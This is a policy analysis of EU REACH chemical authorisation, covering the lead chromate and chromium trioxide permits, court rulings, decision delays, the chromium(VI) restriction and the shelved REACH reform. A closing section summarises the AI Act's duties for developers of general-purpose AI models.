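DCC Maastricht could sell the pigments for almost seven years after the sunset date, under four successive arrangements:

| Period | Why sales were lawful | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2015 to 7 September 2016 | The application was pending | No permit limits |
| 7 September 2016 to 7 March 2019 | The Commission had granted a permit | 3,000 tonnes a year, with other conditions |
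| 7 March 2019 to 25 February 2021 | The annulment made the application pending again | No permit limits |
| 25 February 2021 to March 2022 | The Court of Justice kept the annulled permit in force | The permit's limits, and only four uses |

For about 39 of these 82 months, the company had no permit in force. The period after the annulment was also longer than the two and a half years that the permit had applied beforehand. These dates show when the company was free to sell, but it may have sold less than it was allowed to. From March 2019, customers knew that a court had annulled the permit and believed that sales had to stop, which may have persuaded some to switch.

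The refusal came 65 days before the review period for the four remaining uses was due to end. Sweden's challenge therefore stopped sales only about two months early, unless DCC Maastricht had asked for a renewal in time. In that case, the company could have continued selling after May 2022 until the Commission decided on the renewal, possibly for years. The Commission recorded in the refusal that there was no review report for the two expired uses, but did not mention whether there was one for the other four.

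Even the lack of a report would not show that the company had planned to stop. By the deadline of 21 November 2020, the permit had been annulled and the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the appeal. The company therefore had no valid permit to renew, and the original application already allowed it to continue.

### Sales outside the EU

The refusal could not stop production of the pigments, which already seems to have taken place outside the EU. DCC Maastricht represented a non-EU manufacturer, and EEB's *Response Scorecard Lead chromates in paint* (2019) states that no company based in the EU still made lead chromate pigments. The refusal prevents DCC Maastricht from supplying EU factories for the four uses, but the manufacturer can still sell to customers elsewhere.

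The permit requirement does affect exports of paint from the EU, because mixing the pigments into paint is itself a use that needs a permit. A paint factory that relied on DCC Maastricht's permit could no longer mix them once that permit ended, even if it sold all its paint abroad. After the 2021 judgment, Sara Brosché of IPEN, an international network that campaigns against pollutants, said in the network's *EU court closes door unjustified use dangerous chemicals* that the EU would no longer be a source of lead paint for other countries. This was premature, since the judges had just kept the permit for mixing paint in force, and it remained in force for another year.

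The refusal also does not stop companies from importing finished products that contain the pigments. Authorisation covers the sale and use of a substance in the EU, so a crane painted with lead chromates abroad needs no permit when it arrives. The EU would need a restriction on imported articles to keep such products out. Without one, a European company that gives up the pigments may have to compete with imports that still contain them.

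## Chromium trioxide and permits that cover a whole industry

DCC Maastricht applied on behalf of its customers. For chromium trioxide, a group of suppliers applied on behalf of metal finishers in many industries, including aerospace, car making and construction. The Commission granted the suppliers a permit in December 2020, and the Court of Justice annulled most of it in April 2023. The Commission now wants to replace permits for this family of chemicals with a restriction.

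### Six uses in one application

Workshops use chromium trioxide in baths to plate metal with a hard layer of chromium or protect it from corrosion. The Commission put chromium trioxide on Annex XIV in April 2013 because it causes cancer and genetic damage. Applications were due by 21 March 2016, and the sunset date was 21 September 2017.

According to the University of Copenhagen's *EU-Domstolens dom af 20. april 2023, 4. afd., sag C-144/21* (2023), the German company Lanxess applied in 2015 for six uses. The Commission calls the permit the "Chemservice decision", after the first company in its title. For the sixth use alone it has seven authorisation numbers, apparently one for each supplier. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), a set of questions and answers for companies, describes the uses that were at stake:

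| Use | What it covers | Effect of the 2023 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixing chromium trioxide into products for the other uses | Annulled for mixtures meant for uses 2, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | Functional chrome plating, for example to make parts harder | Annulled |
| 3 | Functional chrome plating with decorative character, such as shiny trim | Not part of the case |
| 4 | Other surface treatments in aeronautics and aerospace | Annulled |
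| 5 | Other surface treatments in architecture, car making, metal manufacturing and general engineering | Annulled |
| 6 | Passivation of tin-plated steel, a treatment against corrosion | None |

These categories are very broad. Use 5 alone could cover a window frame, a car part and a machine component, which may need the treatment for different reasons and come from workshops with very different ventilation.

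The European Parliament objected to the permit in 2019, but the Commission granted it, with some limits, on 18 December 2020. By then, companies covered by the application had used chromium trioxide for 39 months past the sunset date, as the rule on pending applications allowed. The Commission also knew that broad applications were legally risky, because the General Court had annulled the lead pigment permit 21 months earlier.

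### Parliament goes to court

Parliament sued the Commission on 5 March 2021, eight days after the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the lead pigment permit. Parliament, like a member state, can challenge a Commission decision without showing that the decision particularly affects it. ECHA intervened on the Commission's side.

Parliament argued that the Commission's risk assessment did not meet the requirements of Article 60(4), so the Commission could not properly weigh the risk against the benefits. Parliament also argued that the Commission had not adequately examined whether substitutes could replace chromium trioxide in the uses it was challenging.

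The judges agreed with the Commission that every scientific assessment involves some uncertainty, but they accepted both of Parliament's arguments. One reason was that the Commission had not sufficiently checked whether the applicants' information met the requirements of Article 62, which sets out what an application must contain. A company can measure how much chromium workers breathe at a particular plating bath, even though no applicant can determine how many cancers a very low dose causes.

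Parliament's 2019 objection failed to stop the permit, but according to a University of Copenhagen commentator, legal arguments then achieved roughly what Parliament had wanted. The commentator considers this unfamiliar to traditional Danish legal thinking.

### Why missing exposure data spoils the comparison

An error in the exposure figure carries over to the estimated harm, but it rarely changes the result for a single factory. It matters more for an industry-wide permit, because the total can pass the test even when some workplaces would fail it on their own.

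Suppose a supplier applies for a 12-year permit for 100 workshops with 20 workers each, and each workshop would lose €500,000 if the Commission refused. In 90 of them, workers breathe 0.5 micrograms of chromium(VI) per cubic metre. The other ten have poor ventilation, and workers there breathe 5 micrograms. The supplier measures exposure only in good workshops and assumes that the rest are similar. With RAC's risk figure and SEAC's values for a fatal cancer, the results are:

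| | Expected deaths | Value of the deaths | Losses from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's estimate for all 100 workshops | 1.2 | €6.3–8.6 million | €50 million |
| True figure for all 100 workshops | 2.28 | €11.9–16.3 million | €50 million |
| Each good workshop | 0.012 | €63,000–86,000 | €500,000 |
| Each bad workshop | 0.12 | €630,000–860,000 | €500,000 |

The supplier has underestimated the deaths by almost half, but the application as a whole would pass even with the true figure. The ten bad workshops would not pass if they applied separately, and they account for more than half of the expected deaths. The Commission cannot exclude them, or make them install better ventilation, if it doesn't know they are different.

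The gaps in the exposure data matter even though the total benefits are so large, because the Commission also uses these data to decide which safety measures to require at which sites. If the data are not representative, it may grant a permit that is justified on average but leaves the people at greatest risk without adequate protection.

### What applicants now have to show

In its questions and answers, the European Commission draws three main lessons from the judgment. Applicants must describe each use precisely enough for a meaningful analysis of alternatives, justify both the functions and the level of performance they need from the substance, and provide exposure data that are representative of every site the application covers. If a site has no data, the application must make clear that the site's working conditions and safety measures are similar enough to those at the sites with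 data.

The Commission lets applicants group products that need the same functions and level of performance, rather than analyse every screw and bracket separately. An inspector must be able to tell which group a product belongs to, so naming one typical product is not enough, and the Commission tells applicants to avoid phrases such as "various items" and "for demanding sectors". This deals with one fault of the lead pigment permit, which left inspectors to work out for themselves whether a product needed the pigment.

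The rules on customers' preferences are stricter too. An applicant that says its customers will accept only chromium must now show that it cannot accommodate a loss of performance, even after explaining to them why the substance has to be replaced. This is close to what ClientEarth demanded in 2021. A plating workshop may struggle to meet this requirement, because it has little influence over a large car maker and may not deal with one directly.

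The Commission checked the pending applications against the judgment and found that 12 did not comply, mostly because the applicants had not properly justified the functions and performance they needed. It asked those applicants for more information, and SEAC was to issue additions to its opinions by the third quarter of 2025.

The Commission was more lenient with permits it had already granted on a similar basis. It presumed them lawful because no government, institution or campaign group had challenged them within the two-month time limit. It could have reopened them, but it left any changes to the normal reviews because, by October 2023, the permits had expired, were about to expire or were due for review within a year. This saved work, but it meant that the judgment immediately affected only one permit, while others with similar flaws remained in force.

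### The one-year deadline passes

The judges kept the permit in force for at most one year, until 20 April 2024, so that its safety and monitoring requirements would not lapse. They had set no such time limit for the lead pigments.

The Commission missed that deadline, and the application became pending again. Companies covered by it could keep using chromium trioxide, but they no longer had to follow the permit's conditions or notify ECHA of their use. The judges had wanted to avoid this problem, but the one-year limit only postponed it. In May 2025, more than a year later, the Commission still had to prepare a new draft decision.

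Workplaces did not necessarily become more dangerous when the conditions lapsed. The European Commission notes that in an earlier case, apparently the lead pigments case, the permit holder voluntarily kept at least some of the conditions after the annulment. National worker protection laws also still applied. But it is harder to count on voluntary compliance from a whole industry than from one supplier.

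A new decision is difficult partly because the application covers so many companies. If the Commission refuses, every company that relies on the application and has no permit of its own must stop using chromium trioxide, even if its ventilation is excellent. Granting the same permit again would repeat the mistake the judges identified. The Commission could limit the permit to well-documented uses, but it would have to find out which uses those are.

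Most of the affected companies belonged to two consortia, CTACsub2 and ADCR, which had already asked for renewals. Because there was no longer a permit to renew, their review reports became new applications after 20 April 2024. The new applications were too late for the rule on pending applications, so the members' right to continue still depended on the original application from 2015. If the Commission refuses the original application first, a company with a much better new one has to stop and wait. These companies were therefore safest if the original application remained undecided for as long as possible.

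### From one application to hundreds

Once an industry-wide permit becomes unreliable, companies have good reason to apply for their own. Some had applied before the judgment affected them. The permit for use 6 was valid until September 2024. Nobody asked to renew it, and companies that had relied on it obtained individual permits instead.

By June 2025, companies had applied for 585 uses across all of Annex XIV, and 55% of them, about 320, were for chromium(VI) substances, according to Doyle. About 210 of those were for chromium trioxide. Officials had predicted far fewer applications when they added these substances to Annex XIV. At their March 2024 meetings alone, RAC agreed 24 draft opinions on chromium(VI) and SEAC agreed 25, most of them on aerospace and defence (ECHA, 2024).

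Some of the resulting permits are very narrow. On 20 February 2026, the European Commission allowed Castelcrom, an Italian company, to etch and chrome-plate parts for the car industry. The same day, the European Commission (2026) gave OsmaPlast, a Romanian company, a permit for plastic parts for coffee machines and bathrooms. In April, a French plating company received one for etching small plastic items for cosmetics (European Commission, 2026). All three expire on 1 July 2030. The French permit is numbered REACH/26/19, which suggests that the Commission had granted about 19 permits by the end of April.

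It is easier to ask whether the substance is necessary when the uses are this narrow. Most people can form an opinion on whether a coffee machine needs a shiny finish made with a carcinogen, even though "functional chrome plating with decorative character" sounds technical. The published notices, like the one for Doureca, give no reasons that would help answer the question.

### How much can companies share?

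One argument for broad permits is that many small workshops would struggle to afford their own applications. These workshops often use chromium because a customer's specification requires it, and if hundreds of them plate parts to the same specification, their analyses of alternatives would mostly repeat each other. The Commission admits that the applications it receives go "well beyond the current capacities", and every extra application makes the delays worse for everyone.

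These arguments are strongest in aerospace, where a new coating may need lengthy approval before anyone can use it on an aircraft. Britain still issues broad permits for this sector. The UK government (2026) authorised primers containing strontium chromate, another chromium(VI) compound, for the aerospace and defence industry and its supply chains. The permit lasts 12 years, until January 2038.

But workshops that plate identical parts can expose their workers to very different amounts of chromium, which is the main argument for requiring evidence from each site. A workshop that has to submit its own measurements also has a reason to fix a broken fan before taking them.

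An analysis of alternatives can therefore cover many companies if they need the same performance, while exposure has to be checked much closer to the workplace. The Commission's preferred compromise partly follows this by encouraging downstream users to apply together if their use is the same and their safety measures lead to similar exposure and emissions. Companies with good controls would gain, since they could share the cost without having to answer for weaker workshops. The weaker workshops might find nobody willing to apply with them, and they are often the least able to apply alone.

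### Replacing permits with limits

In September 2023, five months after the judgment, the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium trioxide and the acids that form from it. In April 2024 it extended the request to all chromium(VI) substances on Annex XIV except lead chromates. It also added barium chromate, a hazardous substitute that needs no permit, to keep companies from switching to it.

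The Commission had concluded that authorisation was no longer the right way to regulate these substances. In Doyle's summary, the Commission believed permits could not ensure that health was protected, the substances were replaced, the market functioned properly or resources were used sensibly. The first three are the aims Article 55 sets for authorisation.

ECHA submitted its proposal on 11 April 2025. It would ban the use of the substances unless a company meets two conditions. The use must belong to one of six categories:

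- mixing the substances into products;
- electroplating on plastic;
- electroplating on metal;
- primers and similar coatings;
- other surface treatments;
- a closed list of uses as an additive or process aid.

The company must also keep workers' exposure and emissions to the environment within numerical limits, which ECHA proposes for each kind of release. The restriction would not cover exposure that REACH does not regulate, such as from welding, or uses already exempt from authorisation. ECHA also assessed simpler options, including a broad ban on use and a ban on plating with decorative character.

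Under this proposal, the authorities decide once which kinds of use may continue, and every workplace then has to meet the limits. If the limits were low enough and somebody checked, the ten bad workshops in the invented example would have to improve their ventilation or stop, however well the other 90 performed. The good workshops would not need to pay for an application.

In return, companies would no longer each have to show that they have no suitable alternative. A company that makes coffee machines could keep its chrome finish by meeting the limits, even if a competitor had found a good substitute. The Commission says that substitution will remain central to the restriction, according to *European Commission Outlines Transition Towards Restriction of Chromium (VI) Substances under REACH*, a summary by the consultancy EcoMundo. Strict limits would still encourage substitution by making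 chromium more expensive to use, but a company could pay for better ventilation without having to prove that nothing safer would work.

ECHA also had to rely on companies for much of its evidence. In two calls for evidence, about 30% of the companies that use these substances in the EU described their exposure, emissions, costs and alternatives. If the companies with the worst conditions didn't reply, ECHA may have underestimated both the current risk and the cost of compliance. But this matters less than it would for a permit, because the limits also bind companies that didn't reply.

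### The state of the proposal in late 2026

SEAC agreed a draft opinion on the restriction in June 2026. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026) reports that the restriction covers thirteen compounds and that anyone could comment between 17 June and 17 August. On 19 November, SEAC's chair, Maria Ottati, said the committee had also backed restrictions on chromium substances when it adopted its opinion on PFAS, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *Európska chemická agentúra podporila obmedzenia večných chemikálií*. She said the committee had weighed the costs and benefits of both proposals to make sure they were proportionate and workable. ECHA had planned to send RAC's and SEAC's opinions to the Commission by the end of 2026.

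Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, reports that the Commission expects to adopt the restriction at the end of 2027 or in early 2028 at the earliest. ECHA has proposed a transition period of 18 months, so the limits might apply from the second half of 2029. A single legal act would remove the substances from Annex XIV and add them to the list of restrictions, which should avoid another period without rules.

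Many existing permits would have expired before then. Decision C(2026) 50 extended many chromium permits to 1 July 2030, according to CDX's regulatory news summary *European Commission Updates REACH Authorisation Decisions List* (2026). The new permits for Castelcrom, OsmaPlast and the French company expire on the same day. The common date leaves up to a year for delays to the restriction and saves companies and committees from preparing renewals that might soon be pointless. Under recital 72, the Commission should set review periods case by case, but these extensions have little to do with how soon each company could switch.

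Freyr Solutions adds that the Commission is unlikely to process new or pending applications for chromium(VI) before the restriction takes effect. However, the Commission still granted several in early 2026, and in April the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) proposed a partial permit for two German companies. If the Commission leaves the 2015 application undecided until the restriction applies, companies that depend on that application will have used chromium trioxide for about 12 years after the sunset date. The permit's conditions would have bound them for only three years and four months of that time.

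## What authorisation has achieved and what it has cost

Chromium(VI) compounds account for just over half of the 585 uses that companies had applied for by June 2025. Octylphenol and nonylphenol ethoxylates, a family of hormone-disrupting chemicals, make up another 25%, according to Doyle, so two families of chemicals account for four-fifths of the total. Nobody had applied to use 27 of the 59 substances on Annex XIV.

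### Substances that nobody applied to use

ECHA counts a lack of applications as a success. In its review of the system's first decade, *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), it called this lack "a clear indication that substitution has taken place". Elsewhere it wrote of "substitution or cessation", which is more accurate because a company can stop using a chemical without replacing it with anything safer.

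A listed solvent can have no applicants for several reasons. Factories may have switched to a safer solvent because the sunset date was approaching, which is what the law intends. Or they may have switched years before anyone proposed listing it. EEB points out that lead chromate paints had disappeared from Sweden 30 years before the 2019 judgment, long before REACH existed. Factories may also have moved the work outside the EU and now ship the finished parts back, which requires no permit. Some may still use the solvent in ways that are exempt from authorisation, such as using it as an intermediate.

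It is also possible that no factory in Europe ever used the substance, in which case listing it did not lead any factory to replace it. The same may be true of many of the unregistered substances that Coria and colleagues found on Annex XIV.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to track the use of each substance from before the EU proposed listing it and compare it with the use of similar chemicals that the EU did not list. They would also need to track imports of products made with these chemicals. If use of the listed chemicals fell faster and imports did not rise to match, authorisation would probably be the cause. ECHA did not make this comparison. In 2020 it forecast that nobody would apply for nine of the 11 substances with deadlines in 2021 and 2022, so it presumably knew that little use remained. But companies may have given up these substances long ago, or they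 may have switched because a deadline was coming.

### Falling volumes and emissions

For substances that companies did apply to use, ECHA looked at the first 24 permits to come up for review. The original applications covered 19,000 tonnes a year. At the review stage, companies applied for only 600 tonnes, a fall of 97%. (A correction note in the same study gives 900 tonnes, which would make it 95%.)

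ECHA considers this strong evidence of substitution. However, it had received only four review reports by December 2020, so most of the fall must come from companies that did not ask for a renewal. They may have found a substitute, closed the production line or moved it abroad. A missing review report doesn't prove that sales stopped. DCC Maastricht submitted none for hot-melt road markings, but the annulment left it free to sell pigments for them until 2021.

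The tonnages are also the amounts companies applied for, and a first-time applicant has good reason to ask for more than it expects to use. The first 24 permits were not typical. The committees tend to recommend short review periods when they expect a substitute soon, so the permits that expire first are often for uses that were about to end. Volumes for this group would have fallen sharply even if authorisation had not sped up replacement.

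Results for individual substances are more mixed. The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026), last updated on 17 March 2026, lists four permits for diarsenic trioxide, an arsenic compound. Two have expired. The other two, held by Boliden Kokkola and Nordenhamer Zinkhütte, run until May 2027, 12 years after the substance's sunset date.

ECHA also projected that emissions of the hormone-disrupting ethoxylates would fall from about 10 tonnes in 2020 to 0.7 tonnes in 2032, and attributed the fall to conditions that RAC and SEAC had recommended. The forecast depends on companies keeping to their plans and conditions. According to EEB's *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026), 40% of companies do not meet their authorisation obligations, and some fail to monitor workers' exposure. The true rate may be lower if inspectors chose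 companies they already suspected, but the reported rate is high enough to cast doubt on any estimate that assumes full compliance.

There is better evidence that the committees make permits stricter than applicants want. They recommended extra safety measures or monitoring in 52% of their opinions, and review periods on average 2.7 years shorter than applicants had proposed. ECHA did not measure how much exposure fell as a result.

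Umweltbundesamt's *Advancing REACH* (2021), a study funded by the German environment ministry, concluded that authorisation generally achieves its aims. It examined every step of the process using published literature and example cases. Such cases can show how a permit led a particular company to replace a substance, but not how often this happens or how many companies would have done the same without the law.

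### How often the Commission refuses

In March 2019, EEB complained that the Commission had approved every application it had decided on, 185 of them by then.

That is no longer true. In January 2025 the Commission gave examples of applications it had proposed to refuse. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of June 2025 lists seven of these examples: two for sodium dichromate, two for coal tar pitch, and one each for the lead pigments, MOCA and DEHP. The applicants for MOCA and DEHP withdrew before the Commission adopted a decision, which leaves five refusals if the Commission adopted all the others.

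Refusals are still rare. The Commission had made 288 decisions by December 2020, counting each applicant and each use separately, so one refusal can count as several decisions. EEB's more recent complaint that the Commission grants permits "quasi-automatically" is a slight exaggeration.

Counting only refusals misses the applications that companies withdraw. For DEHP, the Commission's list shows four decisions granting permits, five withdrawn applications and no refusals. One of the five was from DEZA, which withdrew in March 2023 after the Commission proposed to refuse its application. The withdrawal had much the same effect on DEZA as a refusal. Other applicants may have withdrawn because they found a substitute or went out of business. The Commission also grants some applications only in part, as it did for Egal.

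A high approval rate could mean that the Commission is lenient, or that companies with weak cases don't apply. Both are probably partly true. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not been lenient, but also that it "no longer" uses permit conditions to make up for serious flaws that should have led to a refusal, which implies that it once did, as it did with the lead pigments. The Commission also said that RAC and SEAC had given positive opinions on almost all the applications it had processed, and that it feared companies would sue if it refused applications despite those opinions.

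### What applications cost and what permits are worth

ECHA estimates that companies spent €7 million to €9 million a year preparing applications. It received about 27 applications a year between 2013 and 2020, so the average was roughly €260,000 to €330,000 per application, or €160,000 to €210,000 per use. A steel company can easily afford that, but a small plating workshop that would lose €500,000 without a permit would have to spend more than half that amount applying for one.

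These figures cover only the applications themselves. They leave out officials' and committee members' time, the cost of new safety equipment, and research into substitutes. They also leave out companies that gave up a substance because an application was too expensive.

For substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction, ECHA estimated the benefits of continued use at €8.7 billion a year and the remaining health risks at €0.5 billion. At SEAC's current values for a fatal cancer, €0.5 billion is equivalent to roughly 70 to 95 fatal cancers a year, although ECHA's total may include other illnesses and use earlier prices. For the hormone-disrupting ethoxylates, ECHA estimated benefits of at least €6.1 billion a year but did not estimate the harm in money. With emissions of 10 tonnes a year, refusing all the ethoxylate permits would cost at least €610,000 for each kilogram of emissions prevented.

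The €8.7 billion is what society would lose if the Commission refused every permit. If the EU had never created Annex XIV, companies would have kept these benefits without having to apply. The figure is therefore a good argument for allowing exceptions to a ban, but it does not show that the system as a whole is worthwhile. To show that, ECHA would need to estimate the value of the illness prevented through replacement and better controls, and subtract what companies and authorities spent on preventing it, which its review does not do.

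The estimates also depend on what applicants told the committees, and applicants often overstate the benefits. *Benefit-Cost Analysis in EU Chemicals Legislation* (2018), which examined more than 100 applications, found that many applicants had trouble explaining why the effects they expected on themselves and other companies mattered to society. The committees correct some of these errors, and the total benefits would have to be overstated about seventeenfold for their true value to be less than the estimated health risks. But some individual permits could still have risks greater than their benefits.

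### Waiting for a decision

RAC and SEAC had issued about 420 opinions by December 2020, counted the same way as the Commission's 288 decisions. The difference of about 130 is mainly applications still waiting for a Commission decision, though companies may have withdrawn some.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, opened an inquiry into these delays in 2023. Her staff asked the Commission for statistics, met its officials twice and inspected the files on 12 applications. Her *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of October 2024 found that the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to prepare a draft decision, although the law allows three. Some cases took more than 30 months from the committees' opinions to the final decision, and the slowest took 54.

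The Commission blamed several causes. Its environment and industry departments have to agree on each draft. Some applications were incomplete, and ECHA initially checked only that, in the Commission's words, "all the boxes have been ticked". The Commission had also put all pending applications on hold while it waited for the courts to rule on the lead pigments and chromium trioxide. Member states sent comments late, and the European Parliament passed resolutions against some drafts.

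The Ombudsman replied that the Commission cannot use its internal organisation as an excuse for missing a legal deadline. She mainly argued that, because applicants bear the burden of proof, the Commission should promptly refuse seriously doubtful applications instead of spending months trying to resolve the doubts. She added that some companies might deliberately submit weak applications to exploit the rule on pending applications, though she did not claim to have found one that did.

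How much time faster refusals would save depends on how many applications are too weak to approve. Twelve files are a small sample, and the Ombudsman found prolonged serious doubts in only some of them. The General Court's 2019 judgment also makes it risky for the Commission to refuse an application that the committees support, because it cannot depart from a committee's opinion without a further opinion or evidence of at least equal weight. But the Commission refused authorisation for the lead pigments in 2022 despite the committees' support, using evidence that had been in the file since the consultation.

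The Commission agreed to publish fuller records of the REACH Committee's meetings. But according to the Ombudsman, it did not respond to her recommendation to review its internal procedures and presented no clear plan for reducing delays. Her successor, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 27 June 2025 and upheld the finding of maladministration.

A summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, reports about 230 applications for authorisation between 2021 and 2025, more than in all previous years combined. Nearly 90% were for chromium(VI). The number of committee members fell during the same period.

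### Asking whether a use is essential

One way to reduce this work would be to ask whether society needs a use at all, instead of comparing its costs and benefits in euros. In April 2024 the Commission published criteria for deciding which uses of the most harmful chemicals are "essential". An essential use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and must have no acceptable alternatives. The idea comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

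The essential-use test would replace the comparison of benefits and risks in Article 60(4) but keep the requirement that no suitable alternative exists, which could change the result for many permits. A single factory that chrome-plates lipstick cases will usually pass the present comparison because of the profits it would lose without a permit, but those profits would not count under an essential-use test. Chrome-plated lipstick cases are not necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, so the Commission could refuse the permit without any estimate from SEAC. Sealants for aircraft parts would probably qualify as necessary, and the applicant would then have to show that nothing safer works.

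The test would be quickest if the EU decided on whole categories of use in advance. If each applicant could argue that its own product is essential, the committees might only replace one long debate with another. Cars may be critical for the functioning of society, for example, but it is much less clear whether their door handles are, or a coating that stops the handles rusting. This is a political judgement, and it would be easier to defend if elected governments made it openly than if officials made it one permit at a time.

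A more serious objection is that the size of the risk doesn't affect the result of the essential-use test. A factory with excellent ventilation might be expected to cause 0.01 extra cancers over 12 years, but it would still lose its permit if its product were not essential. The present comparison would allow the factory to continue, which many economists would consider the better result. Supporters of the test can reply that exposure data are often unreliable, and that workers shouldn't have to accept any risk of cancer for a decorative finish on a lipstick case.

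ClientEarth has instead proposed keeping authorisation but no longer relying on the present kind of socio-economic analysis, which it considers expensive and not very useful. Under its proposal, the committees would consider the effects on society as part of a broader analysis of alternatives.

The 2024 criteria are not binding on their own. The EU would have to write them into Article 60 to apply them to permits. By 2024, the Commission was already planning to revise REACH.

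### The reform that stalled

The Commission had promised that revision in October 2020, in a strategy for reducing harm from chemicals. It postponed the proposal several times, and its priorities shifted from environmental protection to helping European industry compete. In May 2025, Commission Vice-President Stéphane Séjourné told Parliament that simplification would mean "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”*.

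The Commission had shown its ideas to the member states on 3 April 2025, and industry and campaigners both disliked them. ChemLinked's *EU Commission confirms to shelve full REACH revision* reports that Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, called the reform "absurd". EEB complained in *Too little, too late* that the draft would add red tape, delay action on dangerous substances and closely follow the industry's demands. On 26 September 2025, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave this reform's assessment a negative opinion.

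The Commission then looked for a way to avoid a new law. In March 2026, Weizman's *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* reported that the Commission was preparing to leave Parliament out of the reform, and called this a potential win for the chemicals lobby. The plan also had some support in Parliament. According to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană se pregătește să schimbe legislația privind siguranța chimică*, pro-industry groups feared the cost of a full reform, while left-wing groups feared that reopening the law would weaken it.

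On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not propose a revision of REACH. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* quotes her as saying that reopening the law would not be helpful "at a point where we need certainty and predictability".

Cefic and VCI, the German industry association, had warned that European companies were struggling to compete globally, and they supported the Commission's decision to set aside a full revision of REACH. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) attributes the decision partly to pressure from member states, notably Germany. The Dutch parliament, however, had sent the Commission a report that supported faster and better decisions, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledged in its reply.

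Campaigners blamed lobbying. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. The imbalance is large, but the count doesn't show what the meetings achieved. Industry had also attacked the draft that came out of the process, so it hadn't got everything it wanted.

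### Are restrictions any faster?

The Commission told the Ombudsman that restrictions may be less burdensome than permits and that it has become more cautious about adding substances to Annex XIV. The Ombudsman warned it not to keep substances off the list for its own administrative convenience.

Restrictions are slow too. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports that 11 had been adopted since 2022 and six more were in the final stages of evaluation in July 2026. EEB puts the usual rate at 2.5 a year, against an original aim of 11. One restriction can cover hundreds of chemicals, though, so these counts understate what restrictions can do. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions European Commission on its risk management*, an environmental group told the Ombudsman that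 the Commission took a median of 19 months to introduce a restriction, compared with 23 months to add substances to Annex XIV.

Authorities also still have to decide which uses deserve an exception. In the PFAS proposal, SEAC did not assess eight sectors in detail, including printing, military applications and technical textiles. Greenberg Traurig reports that the committee recommended temporarily exempting all uses in those sectors until someone evaluates them. Like the rule on pending applications, this would let companies continue because the authorities have not finished their work, but these companies would not even have to submit an application.

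### What can change without a new law

Roswall said the Commission would simplify and modernise REACH through "comitology". Under comitology, the Commission amends the technical annexes with the approval of a committee of member states, and Parliament cannot rewrite the text. According to National Law Review, this rules out changes to the authorisation procedure, because that procedure is in the articles of the law. It presumably also rules out an essential-use test for permits.

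Little seems to have changed by this route so far. In early September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, it was still unclear which amendments the Commission would pursue. One candidate is the mixture assessment factor, which would make safety assessments stricter because people come into contact with many chemicals at once. If a factor of five applied to permits, a company with exposure at half the safe level would fail the test for adequate control, since its result would rise from 0.5 to 2.5. In August 2026, the Commission's environment department highlighted research supporting the factor but did not propose a rule.

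Industry and campaigners have each listed changes that they say fit within the existing law. Cefic has published ten proposals for simplification. EEB's *Debunking CEFICs simplification agenda* (2026) argues that many of them would weaken REACH by reducing transparency, hazard data and the authorities' ability to act in time.

EEB wants the Commission to reject incomplete applications, group similar ones, renew permits only when a company has tried hard to replace the substance and failed, and withdraw permits from companies that break the conditions. The Commission could do most of this by using its existing powers more firmly, and the Ombudsman recommended some of it too. But EEB also wants the Commission to "clarify" that an alternative does not need to be available to the applicant. Article 60(5) requires the Commission to consider whether a switch is feasible for the applicant, so this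 change would probably require amending the law.

One proposed law still moving forward, the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the European Chemicals Agency* (2026), would amend REACH through the ordinary legislative procedure, which involves Parliament. Its rules on nominating committee members and adopting some opinions without a full session could help RAC and SEAC with their workload. They would not directly shorten the average 14.5-month delay that the Ombudsman criticised, because that delay begins after the committees have finished.

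## What AI developers must justify today

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a company that releases a powerful AI model to assess and reduce its risks, but the company mostly decides for itself when they are low enough. It does not have to show that the model's benefits outweigh the risks or that no safer alternative would do, as applicants must under REACH's socio-economic route. The Act does contain a test of need, but it applies to police forces that want to use live facial recognition to identify people in public places.

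### Duties but no permit

The AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks competently. A risk is systemic if it comes from the model's most powerful capabilities, could seriously affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole, and could spread through the products that other companies build on the model.

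One way a developer can enter this group is by using more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. The developer can still try to convince the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The burden of proof is then on the company, as it is for a chemical on Annex XIV. But the EU lists a chemical because an authority has shown that it is hazardous, whereas the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

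Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, gives these developers four duties:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
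- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

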